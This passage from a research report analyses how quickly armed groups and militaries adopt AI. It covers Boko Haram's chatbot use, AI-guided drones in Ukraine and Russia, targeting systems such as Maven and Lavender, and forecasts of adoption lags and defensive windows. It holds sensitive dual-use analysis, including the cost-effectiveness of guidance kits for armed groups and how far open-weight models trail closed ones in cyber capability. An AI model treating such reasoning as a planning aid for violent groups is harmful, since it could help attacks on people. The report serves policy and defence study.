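Less is known about other militaries, partly because they publish less. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They described the prototype in a paper published that June, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The paper shows that Chinese military researchers were quick to experiment, but it is not evidence that any Chinese unit used the chatbot.

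The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence branch, had been building its own language model from intercepted Arabic communications, and that the model was still in training in the second half of 2024. The unit wanted a tool that understood spoken dialects, which commercial models at the time handled poorly. An intelligence agency that builds its own model can use secret data and keep its questions private, but it gives up the main advantage of a commercial chatbot, which is that another organization has already developed it.

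Boko Haram depended entirely on products that companies sold to everyone. This helped it start early, but it also lets the companies close its accounts and inspect what its members asked. The group seems to have accepted that risk, as the Islamic State did with DJI's drones.

### Dates and depth

The table compares the two sides from 30 November 2022. Trials and training sessions do not count as first use. Former members described AI use from 2023, but most of their examples are from 2024. The American pilot programs of 2023 may or may not have supported real operations. Both rows therefore give a range for first use.

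| | First use | Lag | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram's factions | 2023 or 2024 | 1 to 25 months | 2024 to mid-2025, among commanders only | 1.1 to 2.6 years |
| US military | 2023 or 2024 | 1 to 25 months | December 2025 to September 2026, mostly office work | 3.0 to 3.8 years |

The evidence doesn't show whether Boko Haram or the Pentagon used AI chatbots first. Routine use began among Boko Haram's commanders between five months and two and three-quarter years before it began at the Pentagon. The range is wide because neither side's routine use has a single start date. Former members don't say when the AI teams became a normal part of their factions, and use of the Pentagon's platform could count as routine either when everyone gained access or when most people were using it.

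The comparison in the right-hand columns also favours Boko Haram, because it compares a few dozen trained leaders with a workforce of three million. If we assume a faction had 5,000 members, the 50 people at its largest reported training session would be 1 per cent of them. American headquarters staffs would be a closer match for Boko Haram's commanders, and some of those staffs tested chatbots on classified data in 2023. If the standard is routine use across the whole organisation, Boko Haram may not have met it.

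However, a fighter who can't use a chatbot may still follow a plan that one helped to write. The factions used AI on life-and-death problems, while most of the work on GenAI.mil is ordinary administration. A small team that advises every commander can affect a war more than a million people who use a chatbot to draft emails. How much either use of AI has changed the fighting is unknown, because the evidence for Boko Haram's gains is people's recollections and the Pentagon's published figures are counts of users.

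Boko Haram's AI teams have their own equipment, budget and trainees, so the group can keep its AI skills even if one expert dies. Most armed groups' early adopters lacked this advantage. The teams still rely on outside contacts for subscriptions and advanced help. The Pentagon can replace a supplier by signing another contract, but a state that disrupted Boko Haram's contacts could set the teams back.

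Showing that armed groups adopted AI faster than most governments would require adoption dates for more typical armed groups and armies, including the Nigerian army, which Boko Haram fights. Boko Haram and the Pentagon are both unusual, because Boko Haram had trainers from the Islamic State and the Pentagon has more money than any other military.

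## AI for guidance and targeting

Boko Haram's commanders could use a chatbot without connecting it to anything, because they read its advice and acted on it themselves. AI that steers a drone or picks targets, however, has to work with cameras, weapons or intelligence records. Under Horowitz's theory, armed groups should be late to adopt technology that is hard to integrate, but some kinds of military AI need much less integration than others.

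### Following, finding and proposing targets

With terminal guidance, software steers a drone through the last seconds of its flight. A pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and marks a target on the video screen. The software then tracks the target and flies the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. It doesn't need to identify what it is tracking, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

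A drone that finds its own targets has to search an area, recognise something worth attacking and then attack, with or without a person's approval. This is much harder to do reliably. A developer quoted in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* says that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its choices.

Targeting software combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and other records to propose targets to officers, who decide what to strike. Its usefulness depends on how much data an army collects and whether it has enough weapons and staff to act on the proposals.

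The word "autonomous" blurs these differences because people also apply it to drones that fly a pre-programmed route to a fixed point, which needs no AI. In September 2026, a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the drones Ukraine sends into Russia fly such routes. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that most strikes by the American-made Hornet drone used AI guidance and targeting. Both claims can be true because the Hornet is only one of many types.

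### Guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine demonstrated drones that could recognise and follow targets by camera in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A year later, the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 per cent (Breaking Defense, 2025). That would have meant about a million drones, each three or four times as likely to hit its target as one that a pilot flies all the way.

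Breaking Defense thought this would easily increase Ukraine's killing power twelvefold, but better guidance alone would not do that. If a share s of the drones has guidance, and guidance makes a drone m times as likely to hit, the average number of hits per drone rises by a factor of

1 + s × (m − 1)

If half the drones are guided and m is between three and four, the factor is 2 to 2.5. A twelvefold increase would therefore also require about five to six times as many drones.

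Ukraine has not published the share it reached. Foreign governments have paid for some of the guidance. Euromaidan Press' *FT* reports that a $50 million Pentagon contract was to supply 33,000 guidance kits in 2025, or about $1,500 each. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that deliveries of 50,000 German-funded FPV drones with guidance for the last seconds of flight began in July 2026. The two orders total 83,000, a small number for a country that buys more than a million drones a year.

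*Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones and that more than 70 AI systems are in combat use. The ministry wants every frontline drone to have AI, which implies that many still don't. Ukraine's most heavily used AI-enabled drone, as far as is known, is the Hornet. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026.

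The ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on every target. Janes, the defence publisher for which Rozouvan writes, describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and attack targets by itself. Neither statement shows how often an operator chooses a Hornet's target, which matters more for control than the drone's capabilities.

Many Ukrainian units have solved the jamming problem without AI by using drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cables are heavy and limit the drones' range, so AI guidance still has an advantage at longer distances.

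Russia has put simple guidance on large numbers of cheap drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces the Molniya, a small winged attack drone, to volunteers in garages. It was first reported in combat in May 2024. The state then paid for mass production, and by September 2025 Russia was launching about 2,200 of the second version a month, compared with about 400 of the older, far more expensive Lancet. By April 2026 every mass-produced version of the Molniya had basic guidance for the last seconds of flight.

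Russia has probably also used drones that choose their own targets. CSIS bases this on Ukrainian examinations of a drone called the V2U. Those recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of communicating with an operator. CSIS also cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route and attacked a gathering of vehicles and civilians. That incident is weaker evidence, because V2Us recovered in June and July still had communications equipment, so an operator could have been involved.

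Russia has since used the technology in long-range attacks. It struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, which dates Russia's work on the technology to 2023. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that when jammed, some of these drones keep searching for a target until they run out of fuel, while others strike wherever they are. He is quoted in a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026).

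The hardest part of AI targeting is telling a legitimate target from anything else. Russia did not have to solve it, and an armed group that doesn't care whom it hits could skip it too.

### Software that proposes targets

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone video, according to LexisNexis' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. The company Palantir developed it into the Maven Smart System, which analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract that extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations around the world.

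By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a memo that month ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users above 100,000 that month. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its units, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

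Maven therefore took up to nine years from the start of the project to reach routine use, while the Pentagon's chatbots took three to four years from the release of ChatGPT. The Pentagon could buy a finished chatbot, but it had to connect Maven to its own sensors and records and then train headquarters staff to work differently.

Maven's largest test came in the war with Iran that began at the end of February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Whether Maven was used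 effectively depends on the intended result, because it helped officers strike more targets faster but could not determine whether doing so would win the war.

Maven's effect on civilians is also in doubt. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, but that does not prove the software caused the increase.

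Israel adopted AI for targeting more quickly. Its army called its 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021 the first AI war. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army at the time, later said that software had produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts used to produce 50 a year. In November 2023, a month into the next Gaza war, the army said publicly that it was using a system called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly.

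The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Lavender, an AI system used by the Israeli army, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. That figure does not show how accurately the system identified militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently.

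Ukraine has gone less far with this kind of software. Its defence ministry says one tool finds 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in drone video. SPECTR, a more ambitious system that analyses battlefield data and predicts Russian manoeuvres, was still being tested, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*.

The table dates each start from the first public demonstration, report or project, since armies rarely announce first use.

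| AI use | Start | Routine or large-scale use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seconds guidance, Russia's Molniya | May 2024 | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.3 to 1.9 years |
| Camera-based guidance, Ukraine | March 2024 | Summer 2026 for the Hornet, unknown for all drones | About 2.3 years |
| Drones that find their own targets, Russia | 2025 | Not shown | Unknown |
| Targeting software, United States | 2017 | By March 2026 | Up to 9 years |
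| Targeting software, Israel | By May 2021 | October or November 2023 | About 2.5 years |
| Any of these, armed groups | No confirmed case | None | None |

### The evidence on armed groups

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an armed group attacking with an AI-guided drone or using targeting software.

Hezbollah and the Houthis seem the most likely armed groups to use AI guidance first, because Iran could give them a finished weapon. A drone can reach a fixed target such as an airport by following a programmed route, so the Houthis' long-range strikes are not evidence of AI. Reports on the drones of JNIM, the FLA and the Mexican cartels don't show that they steer themselves either.

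Warnings that armed groups will use AI for guidance and targeting are much easier to find than cases of them doing so. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* that analysts think the jihadist movement is too divided to repeat an operation as sophisticated as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but see an equally dangerous threat in advanced technology. Such forecasts are mostly based on what armies have done in Ukraine.

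The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that armed groups aren't using AI guidance than it seems. Ukraine knows what Russian drones can do because specialists take the wreckage apart and publish what they find. Few people do this in the Sahel or rural Mexico, so a group could use a guidance kit for months without anybody reporting it. Video is a poor substitute for wreckage. Russian reports credited Lancet drones with hitting fast-moving boats, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike told CSIS that a human had probably flown the final approach. Armed groups like to boast about their weapons and could make similar claims about AI.

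### Gilli and Gilli's argument

In 2016, many analysts feared that cheap drones would spread everywhere. Gilli and Gilli's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) argues that complex drones would not, because of industrial, organisational and infrastructural constraints, and concludes that the fears were significantly exaggerated. The paper defines drone warfare as using drones systematically to affect the outcome of battles, which takes far more than owning some.

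The industrial constraint is that reliable aircraft are hard to build. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) cites France, which spent about fifteen years on failed programmes to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones and bought the American Reaper in 2013, and Turkey, which by then had not managed to build its own version of the older Predator.

The organisational constraint is the time and political effort an armed force needs to train crews, write doctrine and settle who controls the drones. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, point out that Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but worked out how to use them fully only after performing poorly against Hezbollah in 2006. Even the United States, which had the most experience, attributed 40 per cent of its drone crashes to human error.

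The infrastructural constraint covers everything on the ground and in space that makes a drone useful. A single high-end drone needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. Flying one much beyond 100 kilometres requires communications satellites, and a military satellite programme costs billions of dollars. In the 2003 Iraq war, one type of surveillance drone flew only 3 per cent of surveillance missions but helped destroy 40 per cent of Iraqi tanks. This depended on satellites to relay its images, command centres to process them and jets to strike the tanks.

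Gilli and Gilli thought armed groups had little reason to adopt drones, since mortars and car bombs were far more cost-effective. Within a year, the Islamic State was bombing Mosul from quadcopters. Turkey became the largest supplier of military drones to Africa. Both developments are evidence against Gilli and Gilli's argument, though the Islamic State's drones were much simpler than the ones they were writing about.

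### What a guidance kit changes

According to an early summary of their argument, which barnoldlaw (2014) reproduced, the main obstacles would remain even if advanced components were cheap and easy to get. Guidance kits from the war in Ukraine are a test of that claim because they are cheap by military standards and come with the difficult software already written.

The industrial constraint has weakened most, though for simple guidance and not for complex autonomy. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages. More than half of the AI-related parts that investigators identified in Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States, and most were ordinary commercial electronics that sanctions had failed to keep out. Kronshtadt, a state-linked Russian company, promoted plans for coordinated swarms from 2021, but there is no evidence that it fielded any, and by August 2025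 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

Price may still limit the appeal of kits to armed groups. A kit that costs k, fitted to a drone that costs c, lowers the cost of each hit only if

k < (m − 1) × c

where m again is how many times more likely the guided drone is to hit. For a $500 drone and an m of three to four, the limit is $1,000 to $1,500, about the Pentagon's contract price. A group that can easily replace its drones would save little or no money. The Sahel's groups can't, and a kit that let them use a third or a quarter as many drones per hit could be worth more to them than to Ukraine. Cheaper copies would make the calculation more favourable for everyone.

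Guidance kits change the organisational constraint but don't remove it. They take over the last seconds of the flight, which helps a group whose pilots have little practice. Somebody still has to find the target, get the drone near it and plan what happens next. CSIS credits much of Russia's progress to private drone schools, which add new models to their courses and pass pilots' complaints to engineers. Armies in Ukraine keep updating their software as the enemy adapts. An armed group with smuggled or captured kits would have nobody to update them unless a state or a skilled ally helped.

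A drone that finds its own targets needs more organisation behind it, including people to collect and label training examples. Ukraine's developers train their software on 5 million labelled battlefield images, while an armed group would depend on software that others had trained. The risk would increase sharply if somebody published a capable system or a sponsor supplied one, because the group would then not have to collect the data or train the software itself.

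Infrastructure is now barely a constraint on guidance in the last seconds of flight, which runs on the drone and needs no satellites or command centre. It has also become less of a constraint on longer flights. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and one version of the Molniya reportedly uses Starlink, a commercial service, instead of the military satellites that Gilli and Gilli thought most countries could not afford.

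These changes are stronger evidence about states than about armed groups. Ukraine and Russia have factories, engineers and national budgets, and allies paid for many of Ukraine's kits. Gilli and Gilli underestimated how quickly mid-sized powers would catch up, but nothing so far contradicts their view that armed groups won't master the more complex forms of drone warfare on their own.

Infrastructure limits armed groups' use of targeting software as much as ever. A group that wanted a system like Maven would need a constant supply of video, images and intercepted messages, and enough weapons to strike the targets it identified. American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in a month, while JNIM averages about one recorded drone attack a week, so a longer list of targets would help it little.

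## Forecasting when armed groups will gain an AI capability

There is no confirmed case of an armed group using AI to guide a drone or propose targets, so nobody can measure how long either takes. A forecaster can still split the wait into steps, estimate each step from technologies that armed groups have already adopted, and add them up:

T = R + A + K + O

T is the total lag, from the day a frontier developer first has a capability to the day an armed group uses it effectively. R, the release lag, is the time until the capability leaves the developer's control. A, the access lag, is the time from then until the group obtains and first uses it. K is the time the group takes to acquire the know-how, and O is the time it takes to organise effective use. A, K and O make up the adoption lag, which was about four years for the Islamic State's armed drones.

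Adding up the time for each step overstates the wait when steps overlap, as they can when a group trains pilots while it is still buying drones. The start date is also hard to see from outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) dates a capability from the first AI system that has it, which probably exists only inside the company that built it. Public comparisons start when the company releases the model, so they miss any time the company had it before then.

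### How soon outsiders get the model

Researchers estimate the release lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

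These figures describe past gaps, but a forecaster wants to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337. Any capability that only the closed model has won't be available in an open-weight model until the next strong release. The 64-day figure is therefore a low estimate, since it measures the gap when open-weight models had just caught up as far as they could.

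The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between the scores of closed models from March and April, while the newest closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

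Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month estimate came from short tasks that test one skill, and the seven-month estimate came from long simulated attacks on a computer network.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to the skills an armed group would need in the field. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

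The release lag is effectively zero for a chatbot that a company sells to everyone, because anyone with an account can use the model even though the weights stay on the company's computers. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

The lag is zero only for requests the company lets through. Companies can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, so a capability they guard well may reach armed groups only once an open-weight model catches up. AISI points out that companies lose these options permanently when they publish the weights. One company's refusals also matter less if its rivals are laxer. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the group used chatbots from both countries.

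Hardware requirements can make the release lag longer than the open-weight gap. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly the capacity of 90 to 120 high-end gaming graphics cards. A group could rent the model from a hosting company, but the company could then see who was paying.

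A group that wanted to run a model privately would have to wait for a smaller one that was equally capable. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, the release lag for most software skills is at most about a year.

### A worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer demonstrates an AI agent that can turn a week of drone video into a reliable map of an army's positions. The table estimates how many months an armed group would take to use this hypothetical capability effectively.

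| Step | Low | Middle | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 6 | 12 | Comparisons of AI models: open sale, the cyber gap, consumer hardware |
| Access | 1 | 13 | 25 | Chatbot record: the range for Boko Haram's first use after ChatGPT's release, and its midpoint |
| Know-how | 1 | 14 | 30 | Low, drone record: the FLA's 30-day course. Middle, communications record: the Islamic State's handlers, from first use of encrypted apps to effective use. High, drone record: the extra time the Islamic State needed to turn a camera drone into a weapon |
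| Organisation | 3 | 9 | 60 | Low, judgement. Middle, drone record: the FLA's nine months between its course and its first attack. High, judgement |
| Total | 5 | 42 | 127 | |

The high value for organisation is about half of the nine years between Hamas's first drone launches and its October 2023 attack. Halving that period allows for the possibility that Hamas was ready long before it attacked, but using a third or two-thirds would be just as defensible.

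The forecast runs from May 2027 to July 2037, with a middle date of June 2030. Organisation accounts for 57 of the 122 months between the low and high totals, know-how for 29, access for 24 and release for 12. If the four steps vary independently, each adds to the total variance in proportion to the square of its range, so organisation accounts for about two-thirds of the variance and release for about 3 per cent. If the high value for organisation were 30 months instead of 60, organisation and know-how would contribute about equally, and release would still contribute least.

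Researchers have measured the open-weight gap most carefully, but it is the step that matters least for a typical group. If the gap is three months instead of six, the middle forecast falls from 42 months to 39. The gap matters much more for the fastest group. If that group could complete the other steps in five months, a six-month wait for an open-weight model would bring its total to eleven months.

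Some evidence supports a year or less as a reasonable middle estimate for the time a group needs to organise. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021. But the cartels already had pilots and money, so other groups would probably take longer.

The middle forecast looks too slow for chatbots. It gives 36 months with a release lag of zero, but Boko Haram's commanders were using chatbots routinely 13 to 31 months after ChatGPT's release. This is only a partial check, because the access values come from the same group and nobody has measured how effective its use was. Still, chatbots probably take less learning than drones because they answer questions in ordinary language.

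### The first group and the typical group

The sum forecasts how long one group takes. A government may care more about when any group will have the capability, and that depends on how many groups could adopt it. A hazard-rate forecast can answer this. If N groups each adopt at a rate h per year, the chance that at least one has done so after t years is

P = 1 − e^(−N × h × t)

and the average wait for the first is 1 ÷ (N × h).

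The drone record gives a rough value for h. If 14 per cent of serious groups took up drones over about six years, the hazard was about 2.5 per cent a year. If every group in Chávez and Swed's dataset is counted, the share falls to 4 per cent and the hazard to about 0.7 per cent a year. The table shows the average time it would take for the first, tenth and hundredth of 200 groups to adopt. The figure of 200 is illustrative, because counts of armed groups vary greatly with the definition.

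| Assumption | First group | Tenth group | Hundredth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 groups at 2.5 per cent a year | 2.4 months | 2 years | 28 years |
| All 200 groups at 0.7 per cent a year | 9 months | 7 years | 99 years |
| 20 groups at 25 per cent a year, 180 at zero | 2.4 months | 2.7 years | Never |

At an adoption rate of 2.5 per cent a year, a particular group has about a 1 per cent chance of adopting within six months, but there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 groups will. With that many groups, the first adoption is likely to come early even if the average group does not change.

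The last row has the same average hazard as the first, but only 20 of the groups have any chance of adopting. The first adoption comes just as soon, but adoption stops after those 20. A forecaster can't tell from the early adopters alone whether the other 180 groups will follow.

These waits assume that every group could start at once, but real groups need time to learn. If the minimum delay is five months, the low total from the worked example, the first group would adopt about seven months after the demonstration at the higher hazard rate and about fourteen months after it at the lower rate. A typical adopter would take 42 months.

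The calculation also assumes that groups adopt independently, which is often wrong. Before DJI's Phantom went on sale in 2013, having more armed groups would not have led to effective drone use much sooner, because nearly all of them lacked a cheap drone that was easy to fly. A group that succeeds may also train its partners, so later adopters may come in clusters.

### How far the past is a guide

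The values in the worked example come from armed groups' record with only five technologies: suicide bombing, drones, the internet, encryption and chatbots. If a new technology is like the previous n, the chance that its lag will be shorter or longer than all of theirs is 2 ÷ (n + 1), or one in three when n is five. The chance is higher if AI is a different kind of technology.

These technologies also became well known because armed groups used them successfully, while failed attempts left less evidence. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* reports that an analyst who tracks vehicle bombs found only one case of the Islamic State successfully using a remote-controlled vehicle bomb in Iraq. The 2019 study describes such vehicles as roughly where drones had been ten years before. Leaving out such failures makes adoption look faster than it was, just as leaving out non-adopting groups does.

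Plateaus, like the one in drone use after 2018, cause a similar problem. The sum treats each step as something that ends, whereas many groups stall. A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying by p, the share of groups that will ever finish:

share of groups using it by time t = p × share of eventual users ready by t

If 14 per cent of groups eventually succeed and half of those are ready within 42 months, only 7 per cent of all groups will have the capability by then.

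The lags are least useful for tasks where knowledge was never the main obstacle. Chemical and biological weapons are the usual example. Kempkey and colleagues argue that not knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only thing stopping terrorists from causing mass casualties, because groups also need materials, money, testing and an organisation that can carry out a plan. Many also don't want such weapons, since indiscriminate killing could lose them the local support they depend on.

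Their model multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of successful attacks. They expect AI-assisted planning to raise the rate and success of attempts, but think physical obstacles limit how much it can raise severity. A forecast for these weapons therefore needs to add a step to the sum for materials and testing, for which the drone, communications and chatbot records provide no estimate. Using only the original four steps would make the forecast much too short.

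### If AI supplies the know-how

The strongest reason to expect shorter lags is that AI may provide the skill that used to take years to spread. Boko Haram's commanders, for example, asked a chatbot rather than a contact overseas about captured equipment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the more general possibility that capable AI systems might speed up their own deployment, and warns against assuming that past gaps will hold.

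In the worked example, cutting the know-how step from 14 months to 1 lowers the middle forecast from 42 months to 29. If AI also helped the group organise and cut that step from 9 months to 3, the forecast would fall to 23 months. Most of those 23 months would be the access step, which includes the time a group takes to hear of a tool and decide to try it.

Kempkey and colleagues doubt that AI can replace experience entirely. They argue that fighters learn practical skills in conflict zones that they can't get from a download, such as coping with countermeasures and fitting new equipment into existing tactics. They have found no group that combines AI-assisted design with battlefield experience, though they think such a combination is likely. Boko Haram's record partly supports their doubt, because its factions still had to test the chatbots' advice, and some of those tests were fatal.

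Software skills are different because the model can do much of the work itself. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks on a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. AISI tested an earlier version on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The earlier version got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders.

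If a group took one month to get access to such a model, needed no extra know-how and took three months to organise itself, a six-month lag in open-weight release would make up most of the ten-month total. These values are judgements, but they suggest that the release lag matters most for cyberattacks and that a group's organisation matters most for battlefield operations.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

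In November 2019, *Virtual Plotters* forecast which AI tools violent groups would adopt by November 2024. Its criteria were whether a tool was, or soon would be, cheap and easy for ordinary people to use, and whether it fitted what the groups already did. The paper stressed that groups likely to adopt a tool would not necessarily succeed with it.

| AI use | Forecast in 2019 | By November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
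| Deepfakes, meaning convincing fake video or audio of real people | Likely | Partly right: ISKP published AI-generated news bulletins |
| Chatbots that post inflammatory messages or find recruits | Likely | Right about the tool, but the best-documented use was advice to Boko Haram's commanders |
| Software that maps social networks | Possible | Not settled |
| AI voices that deceive people | Unlikely | Not settled for armed groups |
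| Recognition of people and objects | Possible | No confirmed attack using it |

Network mapping and AI voices are hard to score because a group could use either without outsiders noticing. Wells found that criminal gangs quickly took up AI for fraud, so the study may have been too cautious about gangs' use of AI voices. The ranking held up fairly well. The two tools that the study called likely were the ones that armed groups visibly took up in some form, while recognition, which needed cameras and computing power, lagged. The study's two criteria were therefore useful for predicting which technologies groups would take up, but less useful for predicting what they would do with them.

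Other forecasts have been too early or too late. Whine's 1999 view that extremists were ready for online command and control was about sixteen years early. Events contradicted Gilli and Gilli's doubts about armed groups' drones within a year.

Vague forecasts avoid such errors but are less informative. In a 2021 United Nations survey cited by Kempkey and colleagues, all 27 experts thought terrorists were at least somewhat likely to use AI maliciously. They were right, but their forecast had no date, so it could hardly have been wrong.

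The 2019 forecast about chatbots was also partly lucky. The products it described answered customers' questions and took food orders, and they were much less capable than the chatbots Boko Haram used. ChatGPT came out three years into the forecast's five-year window, and most of the uses that former Boko Haram members described date from 2024. If ChatGPT had come out a year later, the forecast would probably have missed its deadline.

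## How much time governments and companies have to act

A forecast of when armed groups will gain a capability is useful to a government only if it can do something before then. The intervention window is the time between the moment somebody can foresee a threat and the moment armed groups reach effective use. A defence has to fit inside that window, so the figure to work out is what remains after subtracting the time needed to decide on the defence, build it and field it:

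N = W − D

W is the window, D is the defence time and N is the net window. If N is negative, armed groups get there first.

The table combines the low, middle and high forecasts for an AI capability (5, 42 and 127 months) with four defence times. It assumes that defenders start work on the day a developer demonstrates the capability.

| Defence | Months needed | Net window, fastest group | Net window, middle forecast | Net window, slow group |
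|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule on a hosted AI model | 1 | 4 | 41 | 126 |
| Emergency purchase of a counter-drone weapon | 12 | −7 | 30 | 115 |
| Counter-drone systems in full production | 72 | −67 | −30 | 55 |
| Major US weapons programme | 144 | −139 | −102 | −17 |

The one-month figure is a guess. The 12 and 72 months approximate the American response to the Islamic State's drones, and the 144 months are the 12-year average that GAO found for the Pentagon's costliest programmes. Even a group that takes ten and a half years to master a technology would finish more than a year before such a programme.

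Defenders rarely start preparing as soon as a technology appears, which leaves them less time to act. DJI unveiled the Phantom in January 2013. *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016) dates the first evidence of the Islamic State flying one to a video from August 2014. The Pentagon obtained emergency money for defences against small drones in June 2016, and the Islamic State was using drones to bomb effectively by January 2017. Defenders therefore had 48 months from the product launch, 29 from the video and 7 from the emergency funding. A six-year programme begun on any of those dates would have finished too late. An emergency purchase that took a year would have arrived in time if ordered in August 2014, but about five months late if ordered in June 2016.

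### What earlier measures achieved

None of the six measures in the table clearly delayed first use by an armed group.

| Measure | When it came | Delayed effective use? | Reduced harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on exporting encryption | Before armed groups used it; mostly lifted in 2000 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Missile-technology rules applied to drones | From 1987 | No, for armed groups | Not shown |
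| Retailers' checks and arrests of buyers | 2015 to 2017, during the Islamic State's build-up | Perhaps slightly | Probably |
| DJI's no-fly zones | By April 2017, three months after effective use | No | Perhaps |
| Removal of Islamic State accounts | Mid-2015, a year after its videos drew worldwide attention | No | Yes, its audience shrank |
| US counter-drone defence | From June 2016; full production in 2022 | No | Yes |

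The export controls on encryption came early enough, but they covered software, which people could copy. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could in practice export mass-market software only with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations. PGP, which used much longer keys, had already spread abroad. Ramzi Yousef was encrypting files while the controls were fully in force, and al-Qaeda released its own encryption program seven years after Washington had lifted most of them, so the controls can't explain al-Qaeda's delay.

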